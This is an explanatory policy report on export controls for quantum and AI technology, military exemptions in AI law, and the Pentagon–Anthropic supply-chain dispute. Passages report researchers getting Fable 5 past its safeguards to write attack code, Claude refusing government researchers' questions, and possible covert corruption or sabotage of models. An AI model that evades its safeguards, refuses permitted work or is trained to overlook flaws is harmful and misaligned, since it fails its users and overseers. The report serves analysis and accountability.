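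Governments haven't published their reasoning for the qubit thresholds. Describing 34 qubits exactly takes about 17 billion values, which a large ordinary server can hold in memory. Officials may therefore have wanted to start the controls near the point where ordinary computers begin to struggle. Nguyen argues that stories about the power of quantum computers influenced these controls more than the technical meaning of 2,000 qubits did.

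#### Parts, allies and foreign staff

The rule also covers components and materials, including cooling systems that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 degrees above absolute zero for more than 48 hours. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that an application to send such a system to a Chinese research group would face a presumption of denial. Physicists also use these systems for work unrelated to computing.

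At first, exports to nearly every country needed a licence, including those to Britain, Canada and Australia. A country that adopts matching controls can qualify for an exception, according to National Law Review's *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls for Several Advanced Technologies* (2024).

BIS was more lenient about foreign employees. Roughly half of the quantum professionals working in the United States are foreign nationals, according to The Quantum Insider's *Qubits For Peace* (2025), and requiring a licence for each could have severely disrupted American laboratories. BIS instead gave employers a general licence to share certain quantum technology with foreign staff, including Chinese and Russian nationals. Employers must report on this sharing every year and notify BIS within 30 days if such an employee leaves, according to National Law Review's *Quantum Computing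 Is Here* (2026).

Celia Merzbacher, who ran the Quantum Economic Development Consortium, an industry group, feared that even reporting requirements would lead some small companies to hire only US citizens to avoid the paperwork, according to Income Magazine's *SUA impun noi restricţii pentru exporturile de tehnologie avansată*, a Romanian version of a Reuters story.

The 2024 rule still appeared to be the main American control on quantum computers in June 2026. Trump's quantum order that month called for harmonising controls with allies but imposed no new ones, as Baker McKenzie (2026) pointed out.

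### How the United States measures AI chips

BIS rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,800. Under the October 2023 rule, the strictest controls began at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area.

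An earlier rule, from October 2022, had also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections but calculated about as fast as the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its leading models on about 2,000 of them. A year after the October 2022 rule, BIS replaced the connection speed criterion with one for performance density and extended the licensing rules to 43 countries to make resale to China harder, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

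In January 2026 the Trump administration partly relaxed the controls by considering sales to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, case by case instead of presuming denial. An American laboratory had to test the chips, and total shipments to China could not exceed half of the seller's shipments to customers in the United States. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing had also restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips.

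#### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

A company that can't buy a chip can often rent the use of one over the internet. BIS used to advise that supplying computing power this way was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. On 19 November 2026 it made a large exception, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

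Chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of remote computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Norwegian data centre that rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company would be well over the limit. If a data centre won't explain how it checks its customers, the chip exporter is presumed to have known of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

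The limit is low compared with what the largest models need. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the Biden administration used to identify the most powerful models. But they would be enough to adapt an existing model or run it for many users. The rule does consider use in one narrow case, exempting computing used exclusively to recommend products or content.

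The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. It cites the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

### Model weights and the Anthropic order

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US attempt to control model weights. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) describes a system of country tiers for chips and an adjustable computing threshold for models, initially set at 10²⁶ training operations. The rule exempted weights that a developer had already published.

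The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. So at the start of December 2026, the US control list has no entry for the weights of powerful AI models. Exporting them can still be illegal if they are for a military or weapons purpose.

BIS can also act without a threshold by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, informing it that it needs a licence for a particular export. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent one to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected defenders.

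Officials were worried about a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The letter covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

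The legal basis was weak in places. The letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence that names specific countries, but applied it worldwide. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had issued three opinions since 2009 suggesting otherwise. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented and reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued.

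Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones of its own and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In his letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future releases. The government had obtained, through an export control, concessions that Trump's AI order of 2 June left voluntary.

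### What the thresholds miss

Numerical limits become outdated as technology improves. When the quantum rule took effect, nobody had publicly reported a two-qubit error rate as low as 0.01%, but IonQ reported one about a year later. AI thresholds have another weakness, because developers can get better results from the same chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress depends less and less on raw computing power, and adds that chip smuggling is reportedly widespread.

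A threshold also applies regardless of how the buyer will use the chip. A Shanghai hospital that wants an H200 to train a model on medical scans needs a supplier with a licence, just as an army laboratory would. Officials can treat the two licence applications differently, but they must rely largely on what the applicants tell them, and either buyer could later use the chip for something else.

Governments cannot use export licences to recall model weights that a developer has published. The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, as the US testing framework does, so a control on closed weights helps only until a comparable open model appears.

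Export controls can also encourage the industry they are meant to hold back. RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain* argues that the controls forced Chinese laboratories to work with domestic suppliers they might otherwise have ignored. China had supported those suppliers for years, so the controls were not the only cause. China has also retaliated with its own controls on critical minerals, which have disrupted civilian and military supply chains, as SIPRI noted in June 2026.

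Defenders of the controls can accept much of this, because even a temporary delay can be worthwhile. The US chip rules of December 2024 aimed to delay China's advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). If a hostile state gets a powerful hacking model six months late, hospitals have six more months to patch their systems. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's flagship was eight months behind the leading American models, which is consistent with a useful delay but doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused.

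Another argument for controlling hardware is that officials can count it. Hundreds of advanced chips take up space and draw a lot of power, and only a few companies make them. Officials can't see a buyer's intentions, and someone can copy a model's weights onto a portable drive. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, an older paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared controls on software, data and hardware and favoured restricting chipmaking machines, which even fewer companies sell.

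The case for controlling chips and chip-making machines therefore seems much stronger than the case for controlling models. Quantum computers are also easy to count, but controlling them delays less for now, because none can yet break the encryption that governments are worried about. The burden of these controls currently falls mostly on researchers.

### What the controls mean for safety work

AISI was among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The June order came three days after the launch and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including any foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped make the repair. On its face, it also barred British testers from checking the repair. A second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but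 only for Mythos 5.

An order like this could disrupt tests of other models, because testers often use one model to grade another's answers, as AISI did in its crime study. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the controls could apply to any automated system that sends requests to a restricted model. A British institute might therefore have to replace the grader halfway through an experiment, which would make the earlier and later scores hard to compare.

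The exemption for published information creates a different difficulty for test data. If any of Scale AI's private DualChem questions counted as controlled technology, sending them to a laboratory in Japan could require a licence, while posting them on a public website might not. The law would then restrict the safer choice more heavily. The same applies to a developer that shares its model weights with a foreign safety institute instead of publishing them.

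Cybersecurity researchers faced this problem after 2013, when the Wassenaar members added controls on tools for creating and running "intrusion software". Researchers complained that they could break the law by warning a foreign company about a flaw in its product, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. An AI evaluation doesn't clearly fall under either exemption. If AISI sent Australia its agent software and the logs of a successful attack, lawyers on both sides might have to check whether the transfer needed a licence.

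Staff exchanges can involve deemed exports. Showing controlled technology in Maryland to a British scientist on loan to CAISI can count as an export to Britain, because the scientist is a foreign national. The quantum rule's general licence is a good model for these exchanges because it lets the work continue and gives the government a record of who saw what.

BIS could write a similar exception for safety testing by naming the allied institutes that qualify. The exception would need to cover weights, remote access, test data and visiting staff, and it should continue to apply when BIS restricts a particular model. BIS could require each institute to log its use of the exception and get permission before passing anything on. The permission requirement would also address a possible US concern that a model lent to AISI might end up with GCHQ.

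## Military exemptions and disputes over military use

AISI and CAISI test what criminals and hostile states could do with an AI model, but neither is responsible for checking how its own country's armed forces use one. AI law usually exempts military and national security work. The remaining limits on military use come from the law of war, the armed forces' own policies and the contracts under which they buy models. In 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic went to court after failing to agree on one such contract.

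### What European AI law leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a soldier or a private contractor operates them. The reasons given in Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, are that national security remains the member states' responsibility and that international law is a better framework for regulating the use of lethal force.

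The exemption depends on how someone uses a system, so the Act can apply to some uses of a product and not others. Suppose an army lends a facial-recognition system to the police for a week to look for a murder suspect. Under recital 24, the Act applies to the police's use, even though it is temporary, and the police must make sure the system complies. That could be difficult if the developer never wrote the documents the Act requires. If the developer sells the system to both the army and the police from the start, the developer must make sure it complies, but the army's use stays exempt. The Act also doesn't apply to an army's use of a civilian product in a war.

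This approach suits general-purpose models because nobody can tell from a model's weights who will use it. But regulators under the AI Act cannot ask what happened to a civilian model after an army adopted it.

What counts as "national security" is less clear than what counts as "military". A police unit that uses AI to investigate a suspected terrorist could claim to be doing either police work or national security work. In a 2020 case about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A court could therefore reject a claim that an AI system is used for national security, but someone would first have to learn about the system and sue.

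The Council of Europe's AI convention, which Britain, the EU and the United States signed in September 2024, exempts national defence entirely. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these respect human rights law and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that uses AI to sort intercepted calls therefore has no duty under the convention to assess the risks. In Britain the older European Convention on Human Rights still applies, and campaigners used it in 2021 to win a case about GCHQ's mass interception of communications.

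### The American exemptions

US rules for government AI commonly exempt national security systems, which by law include intelligence and command networks and the computers built into weapons. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it and give affected people a way to appeal, but these requirements did not apply to national security systems.

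President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 came with a separate framework for AI in national security systems. The framework banned some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess other high-impact uses, though officials could grant waivers. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI put more emphasis on rapid adoption.

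The Defense Department has a separate policy for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves every shot. Because the directive is an internal policy, the department can change it without asking Congress.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The clause prevents suppliers from adding their own limits, so it allows any use that Congress hasn't restricted. For example, American agencies can already buy some location data from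 commercial brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine such data into detailed records of millions of people.

### One model, three customers

Suppose a company sells the same general-purpose model to a hospital, a police force and an army. In the EU, the company has some duties whoever the customers are, because it has put the model on the civilian market. It must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is among the most powerful, the company must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights.

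Customers' duties under the AI Act depend on how they use the model. A hospital that uses it to summarise letters has few duties. A version that looks for tumours in scans is a medical device and normally needs an independent assessment before sale. If police use the model to judge the reliability of evidence, it counts as a high-risk system, and the Act bans them from using only a personality profile to predict that someone will commit a crime. The Act imposes no duties on an army that uses the model to read intercepted messages and suggest targets.

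| Customer and use | Main rules in the EU | Main rules in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital: finding tumours | Medical device law; AI Act's high-risk duties | Medical device law; patient privacy law |
| Police: judging evidence | AI Act's high-risk duties; data protection law | Constitution; state and local law |
| Army: suggesting targets | Law of war; national military rules | Law of war; Defense Department policy; contract |

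The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. Britain has no general AI law, but its medical device and data protection rules also treat these customers differently.

Military use of AI could kill the most people through a single mistake, yet it has the least outside supervision. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires militaries to review new weapons before using them. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers programs that only advise a commander. Safety therefore depends heavily on how well militaries test their own systems.

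### Does AI safety language weaken military standards?

Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised AISI's military partnership in 2025, made a broader argument that year with Myers West of the AI Now Institute. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that these groups use the vocabulary of safety engineering but abandon its discipline.

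In older fields such as nuclear power, society first decides how much risk it will accept. Chauncey Starr, an early risk analyst who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people a year. Engineers then write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system meets its limit in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework used safety cases to help set targets, when safety cases should show that a system meets targets set elsewhere. They also argue that a general test of a model's abilities is not grounds for approving it for battle, and compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

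Simple arithmetic supports the distinction between ability and reliability. Engineers grade protective systems by safety integrity level, and a level 3 system may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 of the times it is needed. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy network, which by the same reasoning shows only that its success rate there is above about 78%. That is enough for a warning about hackers, who can try again after a failure, but far too little for a commander who needs a model to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier.

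Errors also build up when one system feeds another. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the Israeli military's use of general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, despite evidence that such models were less accurate in Arabic. If transcription, translation and identification were each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, all three would be right about 86% of the time.

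#### Defence testing in practice

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Defense Department and cloud companies evaluated each new version of Claude, Anthropic's main model, before approving it for military operations. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with human answers and earlier results. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations.

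That is closer to proper defence testing than Khlaaf and Myers West's account suggests, but it doesn't settle their main objection. The published ruling contains no pass mark, failure rate or list of the missions for which the department judged Claude reliable enough. The department also gave Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of vetting, which is evidence about the company's trustworthiness rather than the model's accuracy.

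Their dismissal of dangerous AI abilities as speculative now looks wrong. After the Zero Energy results, governments clearly need capability tests, but it would be a mistake to use those tests as proof that a model is safe for soldiers to rely on.

There is also a case for testing military AI now, before society agrees on acceptable risks, since Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say that agreement could take decades. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) agree that no binding standards govern military AI and that existing certification gives little guidance. They propose extra scrutiny for any system that depends on machine learning and helps decide whether to use lethal force, even if it only advises. Their rule would therefore cover the targeting assistant that might escape an Article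 36 review.

One of their examples is a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. A small desert test could catch that failure before anyone died, so a tailored evaluation is better than none. But commanders may trust a tested model more than they should. Evaluators could reduce that risk by stating the mission and terrain the test covered and the failure rate they measured, and by requiring a new test when the mission, terrain or model changes.

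### When shared computers become military targets

Civilians can also be at risk when an army runs its AI on the same computers as a hospital. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I allows armed forces to attack an object only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Britain and all EU countries belong to the protocol. The United States has not ratified it but uses a similar definition of a military objective.

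A commercial data centre is normally a civilian object. If an army uses it to run a model that picks targets, the building could pass the first test, even if most of its customers are hospitals and shops. Storing an army's old payroll records there would probably not be enough.

The second test is harder to meet because cloud companies can often move work to another data centre within minutes, so destroying one building may bring little military advantage. An attacker might respond by planning to hit several at once, which would put many more civilians at risk.

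The protocol forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Planners would have to consider patients who might die because their hospital had lost its records, though lawyers disagree about how far such indirect effects count. Hospitals have special protection under the law of war, but a commercial data centre probably doesn't gain that protection just by storing a hospital's files.

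The law is less settled for the model itself. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of law and cyber warfare, reports that most of its experts thought data was not an "object" in the legal sense. An enemy that secretly corrupted a model used by both an army and a hospital could therefore argue that it had not attacked a civilian object, unless it could foresee that the corruption would hurt people. Shared models also create a practical danger, because an attacker can study the commercial version to look for weaknesses in the military one.

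Article 58 requires governments to protect civilians from the effects of attacks as far as feasible, which is a good reason to keep military computing separate from civilian computing. American cloud companies already run separate facilities for classified work. Separate facilities cost more, and smaller countries may be unable to afford them, but these countries could at least keep targeting systems out of the data centres their hospitals use.

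### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

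In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. The department replied that a private company should not decide which military uses were safe.

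Both sides had a point. Elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how a country fights, and a general can't run an operation if a company might object halfway through. But a manufacturer that knows its product's weaknesses should be able to refuse to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. Customers usually resolve such disputes by buying from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

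On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all business with the company. Government lawyers later admitted that Hegseth's order had no legal basis.

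#### Two laws and two rulings

The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, using two different laws. Courts have since reached opposite results on them.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
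| Does the risk require hostile intent? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Section 3252 covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The morning after the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed the company to say "we are very close here". Lin also struck down the order to contractors and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

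The Washington court applied a different standard to the second law, considering "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malicious intent too (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)).

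The majority's worry was reasonable in principle, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and a future version might refuse more. The two examples behind it were weaker. In one, Claude refused to answer government researchers' questions. According to Lin's ruling, the agency involved was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive asked about a military operation, but Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

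The judges' concern also applied to Anthropic's competitors. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictable behaviour could endanger an operation, excluding one company doesn't solve the problem, and the department should demand evidence of reliability from every supplier, much as Khlaaf and Myers West recommend.

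On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December, so the department can still keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

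#### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA was reportedly using Mythos anyway. One source said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Meanwhile, government lawyers were telling judges that Anthropic's products threatened national security.

Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and repairing vulnerabilities, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A model that may be too unreliable to direct a battle could still be useful for finding software flaws, since an expert can check each one. But this explanation doesn't fit the department's claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic itself, because a company that might sabotage a planning tool could also train a model to overlook particular flaws.

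The reported hacking would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's rules. The company's military terms for Claude already allowed offensive cyber operations, although its terms for Mythos are not public. Anthropic objected to two specific uses, not to military or intelligence work in general, so it is a less complete check on government than some of its supporters imply.

On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms banned battlefield management and weapons development. According to the court record, the disagreement was narrower, and Anthropic had offered to give up everything except its two bans.

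### Tester, customer and adversary

One answer is that a government can safely play all three roles because it divides them among different agencies. The US Air Force buys aircraft from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies Boeing's airliners, and the Justice Department charged the company with fraud over the 737 Max. Few people would want the government to give up any of these jobs. Despite the lawsuits, CAISI also kept its testing agreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic took its cryptographic findings to the government first.

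The argument for the opposite answer is that there was little separation in practice. Michael negotiated the contract with Anthropic and also wrote the risk assessment that justified blacklisting the company, although the department's rules assigned that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The NSA's director, who decides which models count as dangerous hacking systems, works for the secretary who blacklisted Anthropic. Officials could therefore use an unfavourable test result against a company in a contract dispute, even if the testers never intended that.

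The Washington court counted Anthropic's openness about its built-in restrictions as evidence in the Pentagon's favour, which may make other developers less open. Safety testing could suffer, because testers need developers to be frank about when a model refuses, fails or behaves oddly. Britain could also be affected, since officials there received access to Mythos through AISI. Developers might provide fewer models to any institute that shares its findings with defence agencies.

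The first answer describes a workable arrangement, but the second describes the Defense Department in 2026 more accurately. Two written rules would help. Agencies could promise not to use voluntary test results in contract disputes, except where lives were at immediate risk. Anyone negotiating with a company would also be barred from writing the risk assessment of that company. Returning the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence would satisfy the second rule, but that official also works for Hegseth, who announced the result before the assessment existed, so an agency outside the department would have to review the decision before it took effect.
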